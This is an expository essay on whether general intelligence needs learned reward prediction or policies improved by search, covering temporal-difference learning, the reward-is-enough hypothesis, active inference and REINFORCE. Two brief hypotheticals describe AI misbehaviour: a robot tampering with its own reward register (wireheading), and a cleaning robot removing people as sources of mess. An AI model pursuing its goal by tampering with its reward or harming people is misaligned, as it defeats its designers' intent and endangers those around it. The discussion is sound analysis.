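# Does General Intelligence Require Learned Reward Prediction or Learned Policies Improved by Search?

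## The claim and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the capacity to perform well across many kinds of task, including tasks the system was not prepared for. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s and still disagree about what a system must contain to have it. One view, associated with reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical score called reward), is that such a system must either learn to predict how much reward its actions will bring or have a compact rule for acting that search has improved. Researchers in a rival tradition, which dominated the field's first decades, expect general intelligence to come from symbols, logic and large stores of explicit knowledge.

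The disagreement is harder to judge than it looks, partly because some of its main words, "search" above all, have more than one meaning.

### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels around an office building is an *agent*, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. An *observation* is the information that reaches the robot at a given moment, such as a camera image and a battery reading, and it may be incomplete. An *action* is anything the robot can do next, such as turning left or calling the lift. A *reward* is a number the agent receives that scores what has just happened. In this example, the robot receives 10 in the minute it hands over a parcel and 0 in every other minute.

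The *return* is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward a minute from now, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery two minutes away is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, and one eight minutes away is worth about 4.3. In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore say γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite.

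Now suppose the robot is at a junction. The left corridor has a fire door that is open half the time. Going left, the robot reaches the recipient in two minutes if the door is open, but if it is shut the robot has to turn back and the trip takes eight. Going right always takes four minutes. A *value function* is a prediction of the return from a situation, or from an action taken in it. The correct value of turning left is the average of 8.1 (door open) and 4.3 (door shut), which is 6.2. The correct value of turning right is 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, so the robot should go right. That answer depends on the discount. At γ = 0.7, left is worth about 2.7 and right about 2.4, so the robot should go left. Kaelbling and colleagues construct a similar case in which the best first move differs under each of three standard ways of totalling future reward.

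*Reward prediction* is any learned estimate of future reward, whether of the next reward or the whole return. A *critic* is a learned value function that evaluates a policy's actions during training. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a neural network estimates the discounted sum of future rewards and the training procedure uses those estimates to shift the policy towards more rewarding actions.

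A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities of actions. For example, "at this junction, turn right" is part of a policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adopts a definition in which the rule takes in the task and the whole history of observations and actions. The history is useful because a door that was shut a minute ago is probably still shut, even if the camera now points elsewhere. A *parameterised policy* computes its output using a formula or network that has far fewer adjustable numbers than the situations it covers. The robot might multiply the hour, its battery charge and the number of people in view by one weight each, add up the results, and turn left whenever the total exceeds zero. These three weights determine what it does for every combination of hour, charge and number of people.

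Here, a *world model* means a representation that predicts what will follow from an action. For example, it might predict that if a robot turns left, there will be a door ahead in a minute, open with probability one half. This prediction doesn't include reward. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) points out that the term also covers a stored record of how things currently stand, such as a list of the doors the robot last saw open. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) prefers "transition model" for the predictor because he sees much of an agent's model of the world as part of its perception.

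A robot without a world model could keep a tally of the return that followed each left turn and each right turn. After several hundred trips each way, the averages would settle near 6.2 and 6.6, and nothing in the tally would represent a door. This is *model-free* learning, in which the agent learns a policy or a value function without building an explicit world model. Suppose the caretaker starts leaving the door open four days in five. Once a robot with a world model has that fact, it changes one number, recomputes the value of turning left as about 7.3, and switches corridors immediately. The robot with the tally has to take the left corridor many more times to update its average, and it may never do so because it now prefers the right corridor.

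### Two meanings of search

*Parameter search* changes a policy's adjustable numbers to find a better policy. One way is to change the robot's three weights slightly at random, run a few hundred deliveries, keep the change if the average return has risen, and repeat. Gradient methods instead use experience to calculate which direction of change should raise the return. Either way, the robot can then act on the resulting policy without further search.

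*Look-ahead search* compares possible sequences of future actions before choosing one. It runs while the robot stands at the junction, without changing the weights. It needs a world model to predict the consequences of actions the robot has not taken. It can also require a lot of computation. If the robot chooses one of three actions each minute, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences over ten minutes.

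The strength of the claim about general intelligence depends on what "search" means. Kaelbling and colleagues name two main strategies for reinforcement learning, which are to "search in the space of behaviors" for one that performs well, as genetic algorithms do, and to estimate the utility of taking actions in particular states. The claim offers a similar pair of alternatives, and "search" in that passage means parameter search. On this reading, the second half of the claim is easy to meet, because nearly every neural network that outputs actions has gone through a search over its parameters, including networks that only imitate. In behaviour cloning, as Zhu describes it, training adjusts the parameters to make a demonstrator's actions as probable as possible, with no value function and no attempt to maximise reward. If "search" instead means look-ahead, the agent must examine possible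 futures before it acts. This is a far stronger requirement, and an argument for the weaker one does not support it.

### What counts as general intelligence

A *general agent* performs well across many tasks, including tasks outside its training. General intelligence is the ability to do so. "Many" and "well" need limits. *Physical AI* (2026) defines generality relative to a stated scope, a performance standard and a resource budget, and counts the demonstrations and manual adjustments that a new task requires among the resources used to adapt to it. For example, a robot that can work in any office after an hour's tour is general over offices with an adaptation budget of one hour. An agent can also perform well without performing perfectly. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that a single policy can solve every instance of Blocksworld, a classic planning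 puzzle about stacking blocks, but no general policy can solve every instance in the fewest moves, because finding the shortest solution is intractable.

The best-known formal alternative comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They first condensed expert definitions into one sentence, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned the sentence into a number:

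Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude learner that tracks which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher. No program can compute K, so actual scores can only be approximated. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is also uncomputable.

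This measure uses reward but doesn't require an agent to predict it, because Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings. They chose reward as the simplest way to give a goal to an agent that may not understand language. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a general agent without using reward. It defines one as a policy that takes a goal as input, such as a state to steer the environment into, and whose regret (the shortfall from the best achievable performance) stays within a bound over a large set of such goals.

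Critics have raised two objections to the Legg–Hutter measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to weight environments. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that no system with finite resources can do well in all computable environments. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem assumes all environments count equally, whereas their measure gives them different weights. This answers the theorem but not the objection about finite resources, which remains a reason to prefer a definition with a stated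 scope and resource budget.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a given task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the generalisation is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that benchmarks built on this definition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

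A recent benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-3, puts agents into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The organisation behind the benchmark cautions against treating even a score at or near the maximum as proof of general intelligence, and the AGI Society adds that no generally accepted empirical test for it exists.

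### The argument in four premises

No single author makes the whole case for the claim. The following argument combines points from across the literature, from a 1958 remark to current introductions to the field.

1. A general agent must act well in situations it has never met.
2. It cannot store a separate answer for each situation, because there are far too many.
3. So it must either compare the outcomes it predicts for its actions, scored by reward, or apply a compact rule that covers many situations at once.
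4. Nobody can write those predictions or that rule by hand at the breadth required, so the agent must learn them or some search must find them.

It follows that a general agent must have learned reward prediction or a policy improved by search.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it matters whether a situation is new only to the system or also to its developer, a distinction Chollet draws. A developer who foresaw the situation may have built in the answer, in which case the system's success is evidence about the developer. Any agent with rich senses also normally faces new situations. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* observes that when inputs are as large as video images, each perception usually occurs only once in an agent's lifetime.

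Some arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose the robot sees only a ten-by-ten picture in pure black and white, which amounts to 100 yes-or-no observations. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that wrote a billion table entries a second would need about 40 trillion years to cover them all, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. This count overstates the difficulty, since most of those pictures are visual noise that would never appear in an office, but the designer does not know in advance which of the others will appear. Tables also waste experience, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, because they make no use of the fact that similar situations tend to have similar values and similar best actions.

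The arithmetic shows that nobody can build the table, but it leaves open whether such a table would be intelligent if somebody had one. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply. He thought it absurd to call this machine intelligent, and used the case to argue against purely behavioural tests. Legg and Hutter accept the consequence Block rejected. By their definition, an agent that does well across a huge range of environments is intelligent, even if it works from a gigantic table of precomputed answers. The "cannot" in premise 2 therefore means "cannot feasibly", and the "must" in the conclusion is likewise only a claim about what is feasible.

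### Where the premises can fail

Anyone who gives the agent an explicit goal can dispute premise 3. A *symbolic system*, such as a logical planner, is a program that applies stated operations to explicit statements, rules or graphs. The robot's planner would receive a goal ("parcel 7 is in room 12"), the current facts, and a description of when each action is possible and what it changes. It would then look for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, stresses that planners of this kind can work, without training, on any problem that fits their format. They have no learned policy and do not estimate reward from experience.

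A defender of premise 3 might reply that the planner still predicts outcomes, and it does, since it predicts states and checks them against the goal. If that is enough to satisfy the premise, the premise survives, but the argument no longer supports a conclusion about reward. The defender might also point to the estimates of remaining distance that planners use to guide their search, which look much like a value function. Geffner explains that the planner gets these estimates by solving a simplified version of the problem in which making one fact true never makes another false, so a robot that has moved from room 4 to room 5 still counts as being in room 4. The planner uses the length of the simplified plan as its estimate. The estimate is a kind of prediction, but the planner computes it from the problem's description without learning anything.

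Sutton's better reply is that goal states are less general than rewards. A goal state cannot express a standing aim, such as keeping the battery above half, or specify how much delay is acceptable for a given gain in certainty. Planning research has narrowed this gap. Geffner's survey includes planners that handle actions with costs and goals such as continuing to visit two rooms forever. A more serious limit is that somebody must supply the planner's model, including what each action does, which moves the dispute to premise 4.

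Chollet quotes the computer scientist R. M. Friedberg, who remarked in 1958 that if a machine is to translate languages or practise a profession, people must either reduce the activity to a science so exact that they can instruct the machine precisely, or build a machine that does not need precise instructions. Premise 4 is a bet on the second option. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, hoped to achieve generality through better knowledge bases, which is a version of the first. A modern form of knowledge base is the *knowledge graph*, which stores facts as labelled links between named things, as in "Ana, works in, room 12".

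Geffner recounts that early hand-written programs tended to fail on cases the programmer had not anticipated. Some researchers responded by narrowing the domain until the relevant knowledge would fit in a program, and others tried to write down all of common sense, as in the Cyc project. Whether people can ever write down enough knowledge is an empirical question about labour and coverage, and premise 4 assumes an answer to it.

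A system can be symbolic throughout and still conform to premise 4. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025), for example, presents a logic-based method that learns recursive programs for solving navigation problems. The question is therefore not one of symbols versus learning. Sutton also allows that a value function may rest on expert design or on generations of evolution, and one that an expert wrote by hand would satisfy premise 3 but contradict premise 4.

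### Necessary, sufficient and efficient

The argument's conclusion is that a component is *necessary*, meaning that no agent can be general without it. A component is *sufficient* if having it is enough to make an agent general, and *efficient* if it lets an agent reach the same performance with less data, computation or time. For example, a lift is necessary for a wheeled robot delivering parcels to the third floor, but it is not sufficient, because the robot still has to find the right desk. For a robot that can climb stairs, the lift is only efficient.

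Claims about necessity, sufficiency and efficiency need different evidence. A single general agent with neither learned reward prediction nor a policy improved by search would refute the claim of necessity, but no number of successful agents that have them would prove it. The reward-is-enough hypothesis, proposed in 2021, is that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. This is a claim about sufficiency, so it could be true even if intelligence can also arise in other ways. Comparisons between training methods are mostly evidence about efficiency, since they show which method learned faster or scored higher on the same budget.

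The boundary between necessity and efficiency is less firm than it appears from these definitions, because premise 2 rests on feasibility. A table with 10³⁰ entries could in principle run a delivery robot, so strictly speaking it is very inefficient rather than impossible.

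## The case for learning to predict reward

Whether the delivery robot hands over its parcel may depend on a turn it took six minutes earlier, when its reward was 0 whichever way it turned. The delay is worse in board games. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its reward is 0 on every move until the last, when it receives +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

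Researchers who put reward prediction at the centre of intelligence start from the delay between a move and its reward. An agent that can estimate how much reward will follow from a situation can judge a move as soon as it sees the result, without finishing the game and then working out which of a hundred moves deserved the credit.

### How predictions spread backwards

The return has a useful structure. Everything after the first term in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … has a factor of γ, so the sum equals r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …), and the bracket is simply the return from the next moment onwards. Write V(s) for the value of a situation s, s′ for the situation that follows, and E for the average over whatever chance and the agent's policy might bring. Then

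V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed it in the 1950s. If the agent always takes the best action, the value is the largest such average over the available actions. If the robot turns right at the junction, after one minute it is three minutes from the recipient, a position worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 6.56, the same value we found earlier for turning right. The equation assumes that s contains everything about the past that affects the future, which is called the Markov property.

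To compute the average directly, an agent needs to know how likely each next situation is. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, avoids this by treating each step the agent actually takes as a sample:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the difference between the old prediction and a slightly better informed one, which is made a step later and includes the reward just received. The learning rate α sets how far the old prediction moves towards the new one.

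Suppose a corridor has three positions, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when it steps out of the third. All predictions start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The robot updates its prediction for each position when it leaves that position.

| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | about 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
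| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run, only the last step has an outcome that differs from its prediction, so the third prediction moves halfway from 0 to 1, reaching 0.5. On the second run, the robot steps from the second position to the third, where the prediction is now 0.5, so the second prediction moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, reaching 0.225. The first prediction doesn't change until the third run, when it moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 0.225. With each run, the reward affects the prediction one position further back.

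Temporal-difference learning is slow in this example. A robot that waited until the end of the run, then moved every prediction halfway towards the return it had received, would have 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 after a single run. Temporal-difference learning is more useful when runs are long or unfinished, or when different routes meet. Suppose that after run 3 the robot enters by a side door that opens onto the third position, and somebody calls it away before it reaches the end. A robot that waits for outcomes would learn nothing from this trip, but one using temporal-difference learning can still raise its prediction for the side door to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875, or about 0.39.

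The same update works for the value of taking an action in a situation, so an agent can choose actions by comparing predictions, without a world model. It also works when a neural network computes the predictions, so experience in one corridor changes the estimates for similar ones. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit temporal-difference learning with superhuman play in backgammon, though Gerald Tesauro claimed only "master-level play" in the title of his 1994 paper on the backgammon program.

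None of this proves that an agent has to predict reward. The Bellman equation holds for every policy, including that of a robot programmed only to turn right. That robot's position at the junction has a value of 6.56, even though no part of the robot represents the number. The argument for learning the number is practical. Reward alone gives the corridor robot one informative signal per run, whereas partly learned predictions can give it one at every step. Silver and colleagues use this point to answer the worry that reward provides too little information to learn from.

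### The hypothesis that reward is enough

Silver and colleagues argue more broadly that perception, language, planning and the other abilities that make up intelligence can all be explained as ways to get as much reward as possible. They distinguish this from the older *reward hypothesis*, that a reward signal can express any goal. They claim that pursuing a single goal in a rich enough environment will produce abilities that nobody specified. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to pick out good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and some social skill to mislead thieves. Even with a trivial goal, such as collecting round pebbles for a reward of +1 each, an agent would eventually gain from understanding tides, persuading people to help and founding a pebble-collecting company.

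They argue that such an agent must learn because its capacity is limited. A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn, so some knowledge must be innate. But an early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, might have hunted or farmed, and might have gone blind. No one could hold the knowledge for all these possible lives, so each person must learn the part they need. This strengthens premise 4 of the argument in the previous section, since even a programmer with unlimited time would face the same limit.

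Silver and colleagues draw their main evidence from Go. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero was trained only to win. It learned to handle all of these together and found opening sequences that were new to human players. But Go has fixed rules, and players can see the whole board. Silver and colleagues call it a simple environment, and extending the result to the natural world is a conjecture.

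The hypothesis is about sufficiency. Silver and colleagues leave open how the agent is built. They write that it could reach high reward by optimising its policy directly or through intermediate tasks such as value prediction, learning a world model and planning. One could therefore accept the hypothesis and still deny that a general agent must predict reward. They come closest to claiming necessity when they suggest that reinforcement learning agents "may be the only feasible solutions" in environments as complex as the natural world. But that suggestion covers any method of learning from reward, and they do not guarantee how much experience the learning would take.

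*Reward is Enough* also tries to eliminate the alternatives, and this part of its argument does bear on necessity. It argues that learning to predict observations gives an agent no principle for selecting actions, and that imitation restricts the agent largely to what its teachers have done. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Both points are reasonable, but the elimination is incomplete because it leaves out the planners that Geffner describes, which select actions by working towards an explicit goal. A set of McGill University course slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, calls it a thought experiment and proposes "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title. That thesis would be easier to defend, and a planner with a stated goal might satisfy it.

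### From games to experience in the world

By 2025, as Silver and Sutton accept, large language models (neural networks trained to continue human text) could do a far wider range of tasks than any game-playing agent. In their account, earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems, while training on human data gave models "a sweeping level of generality". They add that developers often refined those models using human judgement instead of value functions. This history is a problem for the view that generality requires a learned value function, although whether such training really avoids reward prediction is disputed.

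Silver and Sutton want to return to reward prediction so that agents can go beyond human knowledge. An agent trained to reproduce the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton therefore call for "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging the result, but a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. They expect agents to learn over months or years, using value functions to predict outcomes before they occur, as with the robot at the side door. Their main example is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated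 a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

Both men have since founded companies to pursue this programme. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that will use no pre-training or imitation. This plan is stricter than the one in the 2025 essay, whose main example began with human proofs.

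Sutton started Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. But he also estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

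Sutton favours a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", where an option is a course of action that can last many steps, such as crossing a room. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's page on one of his talks, describes it as a form of reinforcement learning with a world model in which every component keeps learning. The agent learns a value function and a policy for its main reward. It also picks out features of its experience, sets itself the subproblem of bringing each one about, learns an option that solves the subproblem, and learns to predict where that option leads. It can then plan in large steps. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as saying that an intelligent agent "has to be able to tell herself that it's doing well", which is close to a claim that some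 form of evaluation is necessary. He also told the audience that he had no large-scale examples of OaK to show, so for now these companies are evidence only of what their founders believe. The main reason he gave was that neural networks cannot yet learn continually without forgetting or losing the ability to learn.

### Judging plans by a learned model of reward

The corridor robot predicts what usually follows under its present behaviour. A planner can instead use a learned world model to predict where a plan would lead and a second learned model to predict how much reward that result would bring. It then carries out the plan with the highest predicted reward. Whenever the actual reward differs from the prediction, a learning rule corrects the reward model.

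Suppose people have always rewarded the delivery robot for putting parcels into somebody's hands. One day the lift is out of order, and the robot considers asking one of the recipient's colleagues to carry the parcel upstairs. It has never done this, so it has no average return for this action. But if its reward model has learned to give a high score to "the recipient has the parcel", it can score the new plan before trying it. At any given moment, such an agent acts as if the preferences in its current reward model were fixed, but over time the learning rule changes them to fit the rewards it receives.

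This makes reward prediction more central than in the 2021 hypothesis, because the reward model now connects what the agent knows to what it does. It also gives reward itself a smaller role, because reward must not train everything. If it trained the robot's perception, the robot might learn to see a shut door as open, because an open door would mean a quicker delivery. Perception and the world model must be trained for accuracy instead. Silver and colleagues allow for this, writing that an agent may use signals other than reward to help it learn.

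The agent may also learn to prefer the wrong thing. Past rewards fit equally well with the hypothesis that deliveries are good and the hypothesis that a high number in the robot's reward register is good. If the robot's reward model settled on the second, the robot would have a reason to tamper with the register, a failure researchers call wireheading. More data from ordinary deliveries cannot separate the two hypotheses, so the designer has to do something other than supply accurate rewards.

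### Several aims and one number

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that a real agent nearly always has several aims, often in conflict, and that someone outside the agent has to settle the trade-offs. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of aims.

Weighted sums can't capture some preferences, though. Suppose the robot can spend its day sprinting, creeping or walking at a moderate pace. Sprinting scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, creeping scores 0 and 10, and walking scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights favours walking, even though an office manager who wants at least 3 on both would choose it.

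A single number is still enough if the robot receives the lower of its two scores as its reward at the end of the day. The moderate pace then earns 4 and the others earn 0. But this reward depends on the record of the whole day, so the robot has to keep running totals and wait until evening for feedback. Strict priorities are harder to express as a single number. If any gain in safety, however small, must outweigh any gain in speed, and both vary continuously, no real-valued score can rank the outcomes correctly. If the scores are bounded and measured with limited precision, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on safety can.

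Changing aims cause more trouble in practice. If the office becomes a hospital and quiet matters more, a robot that has learned only the value of the old weighted sum must learn a new value. A robot with separate predictions for speed and quiet can reweight them immediately and compare the policies it already knows. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts to what the user wants, but changing the reward does not by itself update the predictions learned for the old goal. The objection therefore counts against using a single number rather than against reward prediction, since the remedy is to learn more predictions.

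Glukhov also points out that a kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. He concludes that a human designer must supply constraints, and that the robot cannot safely learn them by trial and error. This is a serious objection to using a simple reward to build a useful machine, but a weaker objection to the hypothesis about intelligence, because a robot would need many abilities to carry out such a plan.

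Some doubts come from within the field. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of the dogmas. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) goes further and questions whether an agent's description of its situation will have the Markov property. If the first and third positions in the corridor looked identical to the robot's camera, and the robot remembered nothing, it would make the same prediction for both, although their correct values are 0.81 and 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that agents based on deep neural networks construct their own descriptions and may never reach one that has the Markov property. In such cases, they say, maximising reward is not enough by itself, and an agent also needs a drive for coherence with its environment. They propose to express this drive by making reward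 a complex number, which has two components. The proposal is a sketch, but it shows that Precup, who co-wrote the 2021 paper arguing that ordinary reward is sufficient, now questions that claim.

### Whether the theory explains too much

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Roitblat argues that the 2021 hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that success by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

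The charge is partly right. Silver and colleagues admit that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but they make the stronger claim that abilities will appear even when the reward was not designed to elicit them. That claim could be false, because the pebble collector might never develop language. But they set no limit on how rich the environment must be or how long the agent may take, and they allow for algorithms that nobody has discovered. If the pebble collector failed, a defender could always blame the environment, the time allowed or the algorithm. Rajagopal (2023), in *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, is sympathetic to the framework but still lists as open questions which learning algorithm the agent should use, what its reward function should look like and how it could generalise quickly to new tasks.

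It is also unclear whether the hypothesis covers evolution. If natural selection counts as maximising reward, then reward produced human intelligence almost by definition, and the hypothesis is hard to refute but uninformative. If only learning within a lifetime counts, the hypothesis is interesting, but the gazelle's innate fear of lions is no longer evidence for it.

Roitblat also argues that reward can select among options but cannot create them. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a tree of possible moves to search, and a fixed format that takes in a board position and outputs move probabilities. It couldn't discover that it was playing a game or represent any other kind of problem. This is a convincing reply to claims that AlphaZero learned from nothing, but it is too strong as a general limit on reward, because simple actions combine into sequences that no designer listed, and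 reward can select among those. The question of who provides the format remains. TechTalks printed a reader's response that, in animals, survival and reproduction shaped the built-in structures too. OaK, in which the agent creates its own features and subproblems, is an attempt to give a machine something similar, and it will test Roitblat's argument if anyone gets it to work at scale.

### Expected states in place of reward

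Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its sensations match its expectations. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, present it as a way to dispense with reward and value altogether. The *surprise* of a sensation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the agent's model of the world, so unlikely sensations have high surprise. An agent usually cannot calculate this, because it would have to consider every possible hidden cause. It can calculate a related quantity called free energy:

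free energy = surprise + error in the agent's beliefs about hidden causes

The error term measures how far those beliefs are from the best ones given the evidence. It is never negative, so free energy is never below surprise. The agent can reduce free energy by revising its beliefs, which is perception, or by acting to change what it senses.

Friston and colleagues tested the idea on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a car must park near the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They first added artificial forces to the landscape and tuned them until the car ended up at the parking place without any driving. The agent then learned how the car moves in this landscape over 16 trials, with its controls switched off and random pushes moving the car. Finally, they removed the forces, stopped the learning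 and turned on the controls. The agent still expected the car to travel to the parking place, and it used the engine to get it there. It backed up the opposite slope, drove to the parking place and stayed there, even in a simulated wind.

Friston and colleagues' agent lacks learned reward prediction, because it learned the forces on a car and no part of it estimated a sum of future rewards. A defender of reward prediction can point out that Friston and colleagues themselves equate value with negative free energy, but this relabelling does not settle much.

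The stronger reply is that the experimenters solved the hard part themselves. They gave the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, and their optimisation found the forces that brought the car to its goal by way of the opposite slope. The agent never had to learn from a late outcome that moving away from the goal was worthwhile, which is the problem reward prediction is meant to solve. Silver and colleagues add that minimising surprise does not produce a general-purpose intelligence that people can direct towards many goals. People can direct the mountain-car agent, but they would have to design a new training landscape for each goal. The experiment shows that an agent can do one task without reward prediction when it has this kind of help, but leaves open whether a general agent could do without it.

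### Minds far beyond the human

Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, grants that prediction and reward are extremely useful for human and animal intelligence, but he doubts mathematical theories, such as the one behind AIXI, that extend the same ideas to minds of any power. He suggests that a vastly superhuman mind might not experience time as a linear flow, so predicting the future might matter less to it, and that pursuing reward might be a habit of young minds living in scarcity. He also cites Matt Mahoney's remark that humanity and the internet already exceed a single brain in knowledge and computing power, yet neither looks much like a reinforcement learner.

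Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and the comparison with the internet is weak, since the internet does not obviously choose actions. If a mind acts in the physical world, some consequences will come later than its actions, no matter how it experiences time. It will need some way to take these delayed consequences into account, although a policy that evolution or training has already shaped could do so without predicting anything when it acts.

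## The case for learning a policy directly

At the junction, the delivery robot has to turn left or right. The left corridor has a value of 6.2 and the right corridor 6.6, but these numbers matter to the robot only because the second is larger. It would do just as well if it turned right without knowing either one. The basic argument for learning a policy directly is that an agent needs to know what to do, and it can often know this without knowing the value of each option.

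One rule can also serve many situations. A robot can follow "give way to anyone carrying a hot drink" in every corridor of every office. The return it receives after giving way varies with the distance left to go, the time of day and the battery charge, and a robot that learns values has to fit all of that variation even where it doesn't affect the choice. Continuous actions are also difficult for a robot that chooses by comparing values, because it must find the best of infinitely many steering angles, whereas a policy can output one directly.

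The obvious difficulty is how an agent can improve a rule for acting if it has no estimate of what its actions are worth.

### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams published the classic method, REINFORCE, in 1992. It needs a policy that outputs probabilities and has parameters that can change smoothly. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It completes a run, choosing each action at random according to the policy's current probabilities.
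2. For each action it took, it adds up the return that followed.
3. It calculates which small change to the parameters would most increase the logarithm of that action's probability.
4. It changes the parameters in that direction, by an amount proportional to the return.

In symbols, with θ for the parameters, α for the step size, G for the return after taking action a in situation s, and π(a|s) for the probability the policy gave to that action,

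θ ← θ + α G ∇log π(a|s)

where ∇ stands for the direction and rate of steepest increase.

Take a policy with one adjustable preference for each of two actions. It turns the preferences into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The agent happens to choose the first action and receives a reward of 1. For this kind of policy, the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with its own preference at a rate of one minus its probability, which is 0.5, and falls at the same rate as the other preference rises. With a step size of 1, the preferences become 0.5 and −0.5, and the first action's new probability is

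e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73

A second success would raise it to about 0.82. If the agent had chosen the second action and received 0, nothing would have changed.

The logarithm lets the agent estimate the gradient of expected reward from its own trials. The policy's expected reward is the sum of π(a)R(a) over the actions, where R(a) is the reward for action a, so its gradient is the sum of R(a)∇π(a). The agent can't compute this sum, because it sees the reward for only one action at a time. But ∇π(a) equals π(a)∇log π(a), so the sum is also the average of R(a)∇log π(a) over actions the policy chooses. Each trial therefore gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. The same holds for sequences of actions, and the agent needs no world model, because its parameters don't affect how the environment responds to a given action.

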